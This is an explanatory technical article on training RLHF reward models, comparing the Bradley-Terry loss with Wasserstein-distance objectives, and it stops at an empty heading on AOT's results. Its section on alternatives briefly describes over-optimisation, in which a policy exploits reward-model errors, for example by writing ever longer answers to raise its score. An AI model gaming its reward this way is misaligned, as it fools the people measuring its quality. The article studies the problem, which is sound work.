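# Wasserstein distance objectives for training reward models, compared with the Bradley-Terry loss

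## What are reward models, the Bradley-Terry loss and the Wasserstein distance?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y), which estimates how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's preferences between answers. Most developers fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, a logistic loss based on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Wasserstein distance, which comes from the mathematics of moving mass as efficiently as possible, offers a different way to fit the same network.

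### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example of a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source because the officeholder may have changed. The human judge preferred GPT-4's answer, so it is the chosen response and Flan-T5-XXL's is the rejected response. The label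 records only this preference, not how much better the chosen response was or whether the judge cared about the correct name, the caution or the length. Developers accept this limitation because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

Developers usually build the scorer from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a small layer that outputs a single number. The new layer's input is typically the network's internal state at the last token of the response. The same network scores the chosen and the rejected response separately, and training adjusts its weights so that the chosen response scores higher.

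In the last step the language model in training goes by the name of the policy. It generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A frozen copy of the policy from before this step serves as the reference. The usual objective, to be maximised, is

mean of r(x, y) - β · KL(policy, reference)

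where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another, and β sets the price of drifting. Most RLHF implementations use this penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, derives the policy that maximises the objective exactly:

policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

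Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. If one response scores β points more than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. Practical algorithms only approximate this policy, because no one can enumerate all possible responses to compute it, but the formula shows how directly an error in the score becomes an error in behaviour.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

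Bradley and Terry gave every item a positive strength p and set the probability that item i beats item j to p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is the exponential of a score, so that p_i = exp(r_i), dividing top and bottom by exp(r_i) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_i - r_j))). That is the sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(-z)), at the difference of the two scores. For a pair of responses to one prompt this gives

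P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(x, chosen) - r(x, rejected))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a margin of 2 gives about 88%.

The loss follows by maximum likelihood, that is, by looking for the scores under which the recorded preferences are most probable. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of sigmoid(margin) over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation, so the loss on one pair is -log sigmoid(margin). Writing out the sigmoid gives the form that most code uses:

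loss = log(1 + exp(-margin))

The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair with margin 0 is log 2, or about 0.693. The loss falls to 0.127 at margin 2 and rises to 2.127 at margin -2, where the network ranks the two responses in the wrong order. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so the scores have no fixed zero. Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x leaves every preference probability the same, because the constant cancels in each difference. The optimal policy doesn't change either, because the weights for that prompt and their normalizer Z(x) are all multiplied by exp(c(x) / β). A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't mean that the first response is better.

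*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) lists the assumptions needed for human choices to follow a sigmoid: each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. The logistic distribution is a convenient choice among several. Assuming a Gaussian instead gives Thurstone's model, which is older than Bradley and Terry's.

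Reward modelling also has much less data per item than the original Bradley-Terry model was designed for. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In a preference dataset, each response typically appears in one comparison, so N responses give only N/2 comparisons. The network can learn about a response only through features that the response shares with others.

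They also argue that Bradley-Terry is "not a necessary choice". To pick out good responses, a reward model only needs to rank them as the true reward does, a property called order consistency, and other losses can achieve this. The argument is sound for a developer who samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It is weaker for the penalised objective above, where the size of the scores also matters, because doubling every score changes the optimal policy exactly as halving β would.

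### Why people look for alternatives

The Bradley-Terry loss is still the standard for training reward models. For instance, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) keeps the loss and tries to improve the data, which it describes as noisy and often labelled by language models. Most complaints about the loss concern wrong labels, pairs of similar responses, unfamiliar inputs, and what happens once a policy optimises the score.

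Label noise means comparisons in which the wrong preference is recorded. One ordinary source, mentioned in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is a labeller who rewards confidence in a wrong answer. Some noise is also built into the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the worse response some chance of winning. When *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the model, 33.6% of them differed from their noiseless counterparts, and the scaling trend under study persisted with a slightly looser fit. Purely random errors can have fairly mild effects in practice too. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), random labels for half the training data lowered average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 0.843 to 0.757, though the paper trains reward models on graded preferences and so doesn't test the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Unlike random errors, errors in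 a consistent direction are reinforced by more data of the same kind.

Labels are noisier when the two responses are close in quality. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calculates that, under the Bradley-Terry model, if people label a pair correctly 90% of the time, halving the quality gap lowers that rate to 75%. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) objects that the loss still applies the same rule to every pair, however much better the chosen response is, and so separates close cases poorly.

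*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry reward models pick up surface features that happen to correlate with the label, which is a problem on unfamiliar inputs. A related problem arises when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the fitted reward has to be a compromise. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that in all such cases the best-fitting reward depends on which responses were compared. If the policy later produces other kinds of response, its reward is still a compromise fitted to the old ones.

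The last complaint is over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors, so its score keeps rising while true quality falls. Zhao gives the example of annotators who prefer detailed answers because the short ones left out important qualifications. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy then produces increasingly long and less useful answers. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a network does worse on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. He considers the problem unavoidable wherever a learned model supplies the reward.

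It's debatable how much of this is due to the logistic loss. If long answers win most comparisons in the data, any scorer that fits the data well will tend to score longer answers higher. A new objective can change how much weight each pair gets in training and how fast the scores can grow, but it can't add information that the labels lack.

### The Wasserstein distance

Picture two probability distributions P and Q as two piles of sand, each of total mass one. A transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each place in P to each place in Q, so that the first pile ends up in the shape of the second. The cost of a plan is the average distance that the sand travels, and the Wasserstein distance, W1, is the cost of the cheapest plan:

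W1(P, Q) = least value, over all transport plans, of the mean of d(start, destination)

W1 is the least average distance that mass can move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose P has half its mass at 0 and half at 4, and Q has half at 1 and half at 5. The average distance is 1 if the mass at 0 moves to 1 and the mass at 4 moves to 5. Moving the mass at 0 to 5 and the mass at 4 to 1 also produces Q, but the average distance is then 4. W1 is 1 because no other way of moving the mass has a smaller average.

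If all of P is at the point 0 and all of Q is at the point 3, the only plan is to carry everything 3 units, so W1 = 3. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a common measure of how different two distributions are, is the average of the KL divergences of P and Q from their even mixture. Here the mixture has probability 1/2 at each point, and P has probability 1 at its own point, so P's divergence from the mixture is log(1 / (1/2)) = log 2. Q's is the same, so the average is log 2, about 0.693. If Q moves from 3 to 0.01, W1 shrinks to 0.01, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at log 2 and drops to zero only when the two points coincide. Zhao uses point masses in this way to explain that designers of image generators adopted W1 because a measure that stays constant until the distributions overlap can't be used to work out which way to adjust a generator. Samples of text raise a similar difficulty,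 since two sets of long responses seldom have a response in common.

The distance between two points on a line is obvious, but someone has to choose how to measure the distance between two texts. The chosen distance is called the ground metric. One option is to count the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. "The answer is 12" is then 1 away from "The answer is 13" and 6 away from "The answer is twelve", so if 12 is correct, the wrong answer is closer to it than the paraphrase is. A distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent texts, might reverse that order.

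The Wasserstein distance can also compare distributions over objects other than texts. The ground metric in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures the distance between lists of rewards for the responses to one prompt. *CleanRM* (2026), a method for learning from noisy labels with the help of a few clean ones, moves mass between input-reward pairs. Its proof that zero transport cost implies matching reward distributions requires the cost between two items to be zero only when they are identical. Otherwise, the transport cost between two different distributions could be zero.

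A Lipschitz function is one whose value can't change faster than a fixed rate. With constant L, it satisfies

|f(a) - f(b)| ≤ L · d(a, b) for every a and b

On the real line, f(z) = 2z has Lipschitz constant 2. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some point has no Lipschitz constant, because points on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close. With L = 1 and the edit-count metric, a Lipschitz constraint on a reward model would let the rewards for the answers "12" and "13" differ by at most 1 point, however important the difference is to the user. The constraint is relevant to the Wasserstein distance because W1 also equals the largest difference between a function's average values under P and Q, taken over all functions with L = 1.

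This suggests another way to train a reward model: treat all the chosen responses as one distribution and all the rejected responses as another, and train the scorer to separate the two, with a limit on how fast its scores may change. The Bradley-Terry loss instead takes one comparison at a time, passes its margin through the logistic curve, and averages the results. Under the new approach, GPT-4's answer about South Africa would go in with the chosen responses and Flan-T5-XXL's with the rejected ones, and the simplest version of the objective would not use the fact that a person had compared the two.

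## How can a Wasserstein distance train a reward model?

The cheapest transport plan is a list of movements, while a reward model is a function that scores one response at a time. Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, the theorem behind the second description of W1 given above, turns the search for a plan into a search for a function:

W1(P, Q) = largest value, over all f with Lipschitz constant 1, of (mean of f under P - mean of f under Q)

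Half of the theorem has a short proof. Take any transport plan from P to Q and any function f with Lipschitz constant 1. For each bit of mass that moves from a to b, f(a) - f(b) is at most d(a, b). Averaged over the plan, the left side becomes the mean of f under P minus the mean of f under Q, and the right side becomes the average distance the plan moves mass. The difference in means therefore can't exceed the smallest average distance any plan achieves. The harder half shows that some f, called a Kantorovich potential, reaches this limit.

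In the earlier example, P had half its mass at 0 and half at 4, Q had half at 1 and half at 5, and W1 was 1. The function f(z) = -z has mean -2 under P and -3 under Q. The difference is 1, which equals W1, so f is a Kantorovich potential. It also proves that no plan can move the mass an average distance of less than 1.

### The critic objective

Let P be the distribution of chosen responses together with their prompts, let Q be the same for rejected responses, and let f be the reward model. The theorem then becomes a training objective:

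maximise (mean chosen score - mean rejected score), subject to |r(a) - r(b)| ≤ d(a, b) for all a and b

Here a and b are prompt-response pairs. This is the critic objective, named after the "critic" in *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), a scoring network trained in this way. At the maximum, the objective equals W1 and the reward model is a Kantorovich potential. A developer would mainly want the potential, since it can score new responses.

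Every comparison has one chosen and one rejected response, so the difference of means equals the average margin. Pairing the chosen and rejected responses differently doesn't change this value, and it can rise while some pairs stay in the wrong order.

Without the constraint, the objective has no maximum. If the mean scores are 0.8 and 0.4, the difference is 0.4. Multiplying every score by 10 raises it to 4, and multiplying by 1,000 raises it to 400, without changing the ranking of the responses. The constraint prevents this because it limits how fast the scores can change, and multiplying the scores multiplies that rate. Arjovsky and colleagues note that allowing a Lipschitz constant of K instead of 1 gives K times W1. K therefore only sets the unit of the score, but a developer who changes it has to retune β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference, to match.

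The constraint also limits how much the reward offsets of nearby prompts can differ. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, adding an offset c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x doesn't change the loss. These offsets cancel in the critic objective too, but the constraint also applies between responses to different prompts. A developer could remove this limit by making the distance between different prompts infinite. Mass could then move only between responses to the same prompt. With one comparison per prompt, the best possible margin would be exactly the ground distance d(chosen, rejected), and the label would determine only its sign.

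### A case with an exact answer

Suppose a developer freezes the language model and trains only the final layer, so that

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

where h is the hidden state at the last token (the list of numbers that the frozen network computes there) and w is a list of weights. Let the ground metric be the ordinary Euclidean distance between hidden states. The Lipschitz constant of r is then the length of w, and the constraint becomes |w| ≤ 1.

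Because r is linear, the mean chosen score is w times the mean chosen hidden state, and likewise for rejected responses. The objective reduces to w · Δ, where Δ is the mean chosen hidden state minus the mean rejected one. A vector of length 1 has the largest dot product with Δ when it points the same way, so the optimum is

w = Δ / |Δ|, with value |Δ|

With two features, for example, the means might be (3.0, 1.2) for chosen responses and (0.6, 0.5) for rejected ones. Then Δ = (2.4, 0.7), which has length 2.5, and dividing Δ by its length gives the best weights, (0.96, 0.28), without gradient descent.

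The value 2.5 is a lower bound on W1 because the constraint also allows nonlinear functions, and the gap can be large. Suppose a single feature tracks length, with half the rejected responses too short at -1, half too long at +1, and all the chosen responses at 0. Both means are 0, so Δ = 0 and the linear head learns nothing. But all the mass has to move a distance of 1, so W1 = 1. The function f(z) = -|z| attains this value by scoring the chosen responses 0 and the rejected ones -1. A head with a hidden layer could represent this function.

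Any network that satisfies the constraint also gives a lower bound, but only on the distance between the samples used to compute its averages. A flexible network can separate two small samples by their accidental differences, so its estimate can exceed the distance between the underlying distributions.

### Training a deeper critic

A deeper head needs gradient descent and some way to enforce the constraint. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, introduced the gradient penalty, which charges the network for slopes that differ from 1. They used it to train image generators. Carried over to preference data, with a frozen language model underneath, one round of training would go as follows:

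1. Draw a batch of comparisons and compute the hidden state of every chosen and rejected response.
2. Pass each hidden state through the head to get a score.
3. Subtract the mean rejected score from the mean chosen score.
4. For each comparison, pick a random point on the straight line between the two hidden states. Compute the gradient of the score at that point, which gives the direction and rate of steepest increase.
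5. Compute the loss below, update the head's weights to reduce it, and go on to the next batch.

loss = -(mean chosen score - mean rejected score) + λ · mean of (gradient length - 1)²

For example, a batch of three comparisons might have chosen scores of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and rejected scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The means are 0.8 and 0.4, so the difference is 0.4. If the gradient lengths at the three random points are 1.3, 0.9 and 1.0, their mean squared deviation from 1 is about 0.033. Gulrajani and colleagues used λ = 10 in all their experiments, which makes the penalty about 0.33 and the loss about -0.07. The rejected response scores higher in the second comparison, but those two scores affect the loss only through the means.

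The penalty is soft, so the network will exceed the limit, by an amount that can be calculated for the linear head. If w points along Δ and has length s, the loss is -s|Δ| + λ(s - 1)², which is smallest at s = 1 + |Δ|/(2λ). With |Δ| = 2.5 and λ = 10, the length is 1.125 instead of 1, and the difference in mean scores is 2.81 instead of 2.5. A soft penalty can therefore make this difference larger than the true maximum, and the excess grows with the distance between the distributions.

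The penalty also applies to slopes below 1, which the constraint allows. The reason is that, as Gulrajani and colleagues prove, under mild conditions a Kantorovich potential has gradient length 1 almost everywhere on both distributions, and along the straight lines between points that the optimal plan matches. They also tried penalising only slopes above 1 and found it slightly worse in early runs, but didn't study this fully. On preference data, the target slope of 1 is more of a rule of thumb, because the optimal plan needn't match a chosen response with the rejected response to the same prompt.

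The penalty also rules out batch normalisation, because it makes the score of one example depend on the others in the batch. Gulrajani and colleagues recommend layer normalisation instead. Language models normally use that or something similar already, so the restriction matters little for them.

Weight clipping came before the gradient penalty. After each update, Arjovsky and colleagues reset any weight outside a small range, such as -0.01 to 0.01, to the nearest end of the range. Bounding the weights also bounds the network's slope, although the slope's bound, K, depends on the architecture and isn't set directly. Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint, but used it because it was simple and worked well enough. The weights take a long time to reach their limits if the range is wide, and the training signal can vanish across many layers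 if it is narrow.

Clipping also distorts what the network learns, as the linear example shows. If each weight must lie between -0.707 and 0.707, the best choice is to set both to 0.707. The vector still has length 1, but the value falls from 2.5 to 2.19. The second feature now gets as much weight as the first, although chosen and rejected responses differ less than a third as much on it.

Deep networks behaved similarly when Gulrajani and colleagues trained them with clipping, with the weights piling up at the two ends of the range. In one experiment, they trained critics to separate a toy dataset from a copy with added Gaussian noise. Both distributions stayed fixed, as they would in a preference dataset. The clipped critics learned very simple functions that missed much of the data's shape, while critics trained with a gradient penalty didn't have this problem. *On the regularization of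 Wasserstein GANs* (2017) gives a theoretical reason. In networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with zero), hardly any function that clipping permits reaches the maximum permitted slope, so a clipped network can almost never represent the optimal critic.

Spectral normalisation rescales each weight matrix as a whole, dividing it by its largest singular value. This value, which *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also calls the operator norm, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After the division, the layer can't increase distances. ReLU can't either, so a stack of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In the linear example, the matrix is the single row w and its largest singular value is |w|, so spectral normalisation allows exactly the right answer.

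Constraining a whole transformer is much harder than constraining only a small head, as the loop above does. Transformers add the input of each block back to its output. If a block has Lipschitz constant 1, the sum can have constant 2, and the bound for 32 blocks is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. The true constant may be far smaller, but a bound that large is not useful. Attention layers complicate the calculation further by multiplying activations together.

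### Why text is awkward

Step 4 of the loop needs points between a chosen and a rejected response. For two images of the same size, averaging their pixels gives an obvious midpoint. But text reaches a network as a sequence of token numbers, and token 600 isn't meaningfully halfway between tokens 500 and 700.

One workaround is to write each token as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. Unlike tokens, these vectors have midpoints. Gulrajani and colleagues used them to train a character-level generator of 32-character text samples. But the Euclidean distance between any two different one-hot vectors is √2, so "good" is as far from "excellent" as from "terrible". Adding a word at the start of a response also shifts every later token, so the new response is far from the original by this measure.

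Hidden states avoid some of these problems. The last token's hidden state has the same size however long the response is, and the score has a gradient at the midpoint of two hidden states even if no text produces that midpoint. But the language model now determines the ground metric, which limits how far apart the scores of "12" and "13" can be. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), points out that a different metric can also change which points the optimal plan matches, even if both distributions stay the same.

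Constraining the head isn't enough if the language model trains along with it, as it usually does in reward models. Doubling every hidden state doubles Δ, so the scores can grow without limit while the head still satisfies its constraint. Rescaling each hidden state to length 1 prevents this. A linear head with |w| ≤ 1 then gives scores between -1 and 1, and the objective can't exceed 2. But the language model can still move the hidden states of all chosen responses to one side of the sphere and those of all rejected responses to the other. The constraint then limits the range of the scores but does little to limit how they vary with the text. The objective remains an estimate of a distance between responses only if the developer fixes the metric in advance, for instance by taking it from a frozen copy of the model.

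*Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) chooses a metric to suit the task. It measures the distance between two states by the expected number of moves an agent needs to get from one to the other. In a grid, for example, two squares on opposite sides of a wall have similar coordinates but are many moves apart. The paper shows that the Lipschitz constraint holds if the function changes by at most 1, on average, with each move. The agent's own experience is enough to check this, without interpolated points.

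A similar check would work on text. The developer could take pairs of real responses, compute the distance between them in a frozen model, and penalise any pair whose scores differ by more than that distance. This avoids invented midpoints but leaves open which distance to use, and text has no natural counterpart to the number of moves. In 2021, Durugkar and colleagues described how to enforce the constraint properly in adversarial training as an open problem.

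### From image generators to learned rewards

The critic objective entered deep learning through generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator produces samples, often images, a second network learns to tell them from real data, and the generator trains on the second network's output. The second network was originally a classifier with a logistic loss. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the classifier with a critic, taking real images as P and generated ones as Q.

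"Wasserstein GAN" illustrated the benefit by training a standard GAN classifier and a critic to optimality on two Gaussian distributions. The classifier soon separated the two and its output went flat, which left almost no gradient for improving a generator. The critic settled on a nearly linear function with a usable slope everywhere. Gulrajani and colleagues later trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small images, once with the standard GAN loss and once with a critic and gradient penalty. They then applied a moderate threshold on an automatic measure of image quality. Only the critic version passed for 147 architectures, both versions passed for 42, neither passed for 11, and there were none for which only the standard version passed.

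These results are weaker evidence for reward modelling than they may seem. An image generator learns from the critic's gradient with respect to each pixel, so it can't learn where the critic's output is flat. A language model produces discrete tokens, and reinforcement learning usually trains it on the score without using that gradient. The GAN experiments show that neural networks can optimise the critic objective, but they don't test whether the resulting scores match human preferences better than scores trained with a logistic loss.

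Reinforcement learning is a closer precedent because there the critic's output serves as a reward. In imitation learning, an agent tries to copy an expert's recorded behaviour. P is the distribution of the expert's situations and actions, Q is the agent's, and the agent earns reward for doing what the critic scores highly. Zhu and colleagues trace this use of a dual critic to work from 2019.

*Noise-Guided Transport* (Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis, 2026) uses a variant for cases with very little expert data. Its potential h measures the mismatch between a trainable network and a frozen random one. Training lowers the mismatch on expert data and raises it on the agent's data, and the reward is exp(-h), which lies between 0 and 1. The paper bounds the Lipschitz constant of h by the sum of the two networks' constants, multiplied by the constant of the function that compares them. The method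 performed well on simulated control tasks, including humanoid movement, with as few as 20 expert transitions.

The distributions needn't involve an expert. Durugkar and colleagues place all of the target distribution on a goal state. In their simulated robotics tasks, this reward sped up learning about as much as one based on the true distance to the goal. *Exploration by Running Away from the Past* (Le Tolguenec, Besse and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent's recent behaviour with a mixture of its recent and past behaviour, and uses the Kantorovich potential directly as the reward for exploring. The loss is the difference of means plus a penalty when the potential changes by more than 1 between successive states. The penalty's weight rises when the change exceeds this limit and falls when it stays within it, so there is no fixed λ to choose.

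In all of these systems, at least one of the two distributions comes from a generator or agent that keeps changing. If the agent finds behaviour that scores highly but looks nothing like the expert's, that behaviour becomes part of Q, and the next critic update lowers its score. With a fixed preference dataset, the rejected responses stay the same, and the critic is not retrained on what the policy produces later. This makes training simpler, because the critic can be trained to convergence on fixed data, but its errors are not exposed and corrected as they are in the GAN and imitation settings.

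*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) trains a reward model and a language model against each other, updating them in turn. The reward model learns to score reference answers above the language model's current answers. Its objective starts as a difference of mean scores, but the paper acknowledges that this isn't strictly a Wasserstein distance because the reward model has no Lipschitz constraint. For stability, the implementation replaces the difference of means with the Bradley-Terry loss, both on these pairs of reference and model answers and on the human comparisons. Any gains it reports therefore come from adversarial training with a logistic loss and can't be credited to the difference-of-means objective.

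## What changes when the distance is taken between scores instead of responses?

The critic objective needs a distance between texts, which causes the problems with token midpoints and drifting hidden states. Score-space objectives don't need one, because the reward model has already turned each response into a number, and the distance between two scores is the size of their difference. A developer can then measure the Wasserstein distance between the list of scores for chosen responses and the list for rejected ones.

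### Transport on a line

Because scores lie on a line, the best transport plan can be found by sorting, without a search. Matching the lowest score in one list with the lowest in the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on always gives the least total distance.

To see why, take scores a ≤ b from one list and c ≤ d from the other. Sorted matching gives the differences a - c and b - d, while crossed matching gives a - d and b - c. Both pairs have the same sum, but the sorted differences lie between the crossed ones. A convex function, whose graph is straight or curves upward, never has a larger total at two inner points than at two outer points with the same sum. Uncrossing a pair of matches therefore never raises the total over all matches, and repeated uncrossing leads to the sorted order. The argument applies to the absolute difference, which defines W1, and to the logistic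 loss, since log(1 + exp(-margin)) is convex in the margin.

For whole distributions, the quantile function Q(p) gives the score below which a fraction p of the responses fall, and

W1 = average over p from 0 to 1 of |Q_chosen(p) - Q_rejected(p)|

For two lists of equal length, the distance is the average gap between scores of the same rank. Sorting n scores takes roughly n log n steps. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026) state in *PLOT* that solving a general transport problem exactly takes around n³ log n, so for a thousand responses sorting takes about a million times fewer steps. Nguyen (2025), in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, describes methods that use this faster computation by projecting high-dimensional data onto many lines and solving a transport problem on each. A reward model resembles one such projection, except that its direction is learned during training.

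### Direction and scale

Maximising W1 between the scores would still be a bad way to train a reward model. Suppose the chosen responses score 3 and 1 and the rejected ones 2 and 0. The sorted gaps are both 1, so W1 = 1. Swapping the two sets of scores leaves W1 at 1. Flipping the sign of every score also never changes W1, so a reward model and its exact opposite get the same objective value, and training could widen the gap with the rejected responses scoring higher.

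W1 also grows with the scale of the scores, as the critic objective would without its Lipschitz constraint. Adding that constraint here would again require a measure of distance between texts.

First-order stochastic dominance adds the direction that the distance lacks. The chosen scores dominate the rejected scores if Q_chosen(p) is at least Q_rejected(p) for every p. Equivalently, for any threshold, the share of chosen responses that score above it is at least as large as the share of rejected ones. Dominance holds in the first example, because 3 is above 2 and 1 is above 0. It is a stronger condition than a higher mean. Chosen scores of 10 and 0 have a mean of 5, against 1 for rejected scores of 1 and 1, but they don't dominate because the lowest chosen score is below the lowest rejected one. When dominance holds, no gap is negative, so W1 equals the difference in mean scores, which the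 critic objective maximises.

To train towards dominance, a developer needs a measure of how far the scores are from it. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) applies a penalty to each gap between matching quantiles of the chosen and rejected scores, then averages the penalties. The simplest penalty counts the reversed gaps, where the rejected score is higher, but small changes to the scores don't change the count, so gradient descent can't use it. The hinge penalty, max(0, -gap), instead penalizes each reversed gap by its size. Its average is a one-sided Wasserstein distance, equal to the W1 distance from the chosen scores to the nearest distribution that dominates the rejected scores.

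A reward model that gives every response the same score has a hinge penalty of zero, because equal quantiles satisfy the definition of dominance. Requiring each quantile gap to exceed a positive margin rules this out. The logistic loss also rules it out, because it keeps falling as the gap grows. It weakens the incentive to inflate scores as well, since widening a gap from 2 to 20 lowers the loss by only 0.127.

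### What sorting does to the comparisons

Sorting the scores discards the information about which responses were compared with each other. With the same chosen scores (3 and 1) and rejected scores (2 and 0), the comparisons could have been (3, 2) and (1, 0), where the chosen score is written first. The reward model would then rank both pairs correctly. If the comparisons were (3, 0) and (1, 2), it would rank only the first pair correctly. W1 is 1 in both cases. The table gives the average loss for two ways of matching scores and two shapes of loss, where the linear loss is minus the margin.

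| Loss | Compared as (3, 2), (1, 0) | Compared as (3, 0), (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, matched by pair (Bradley-Terry) | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Logistic, matched by rank | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Linear, matched by pair | -1 | -1 |
| Linear, matched by rank | -1 | -1 |

The choice of how to match scores is therefore separate from the choice of loss shape. Matching doesn't affect a linear loss such as the critic objective, but it does affect a logistic loss, where sorting the scores discards the evidence that one comparison came out wrong.

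The gradients also differ. In the second case, the Bradley-Terry loss gives the misranked pair a weight of 0.73 and the other pair a weight of 0.05. After sorting, both matches get a weight of 0.27.

For any fixed set of scores, the logistic loss computed after matching chosen and rejected scores by rank is at most the Bradley-Terry loss, because sorted matching minimises every convex cost of the score difference. A reward model with a low Bradley-Terry loss therefore also has a low sorted loss, but a model with a low sorted loss can have a high Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose 100 chosen responses score 1, 2, 3, ..., 100 and 100 rejected responses score 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, ..., 99.5. When the scores are matched by rank, each chosen score is half a point above its rejected counterpart. But if each chosen response from 1 to 99 was originally compared with the rejected response half a point above it,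 and the chosen response at 100 with the rejected one at 0.5, the reward model ranks only one of the 100 pairs correctly.

Such cases can arise when scores differ more between prompts than between the two answers to one prompt. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers score 13 and 10 on one prompt and 1 and 2 on another. Sorting matches 13 with 10 and 1 with 2, and the logistic loss is 0.68. Subtracting 10 from both scores on the first prompt leaves each prompt's margin unchanged but lowers the sorted loss to 0.31. A reward model trained on the sorted loss could therefore reduce it by shifting both of a prompt's scores up or down together, without learning anything about which answer is better.

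### Alignment via Optimal Transport

Melnyk and colleagues, who worked at IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, turned the sorted logistic loss into a training method called Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT). AOT trains a policy and has no separate reward model. In this it follows direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy:

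r(x, y) = β · log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Any policy then defines an implicit reward. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the Z(x) terms cancel within each pair, and trains the policy on the result.

The unpaired version of AOT needs only a set of chosen responses and a set of rejected ones, which may answer different prompts. Each training step goes as follows:

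1. Draw equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses.
2. For each response, compute the log-ratio, log(policy probability / reference probability).
3. Sort the chosen log-ratios and the rejected log-ratios separately.
4. Subtract each rejected log-ratio from the chosen one of the same rank, multiply by β, apply the logistic loss and average.
5. Update the policy, treating the current matching as fixed.

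For each preference pair in the batch, the paired version computes a margin, the log-ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's, under both the policy and the reference. It sorts the two lists of margins and trains the policy's margins to dominate the reference's. Each margin uses two responses from the same pair, but sorting may match the policy's margin on one prompt with the reference's margin on another.

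With a single comparison in the batch, there is nothing to sort, so both versions reduce to DPO. The code change is therefore small, and Melnyk and colleagues made it available in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library.

The unpaired version drops the Z(x) term even though it no longer cancels between prompts, so it compares log-ratios rather than full implicit rewards. This may be an advantage. A policy's probabilities for a prompt must sum to one, so the policy can't raise the log-ratio of every possible response to that prompt at once. A separate reward model has no such limit and could lower the loss much more freely by shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt together. AOT's results therefore don't necessarily carry over to a reward model trained on the same sorted loss.

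Melnyk and colleagues also prove a bound for the policy that minimises the sorted loss on n training examples. Its expected dominance violation on the full distribution exceeds that of the best available policy by at most a constant times n^(-1/2), so four times as much data halves the bound. If some available policy achieves full dominance and the penalty is the squared hinge, the violation itself shrinks to zero at this rate. The proof assumes bounded log-ratios, a convex penalty with bounded slope, and a policy that changes smoothly with its parameters.

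The rate is better because scores lie on a line, whereas Wasserstein distances between high-dimensional distributions usually take far more samples to estimate. But the constant in the proof grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, so the bound is loose for a network with many more parameters than examples. The theorem also concerns dominance, which can hold even when the reward model ranks most individual pairs incorrectly.

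### How AOT performed

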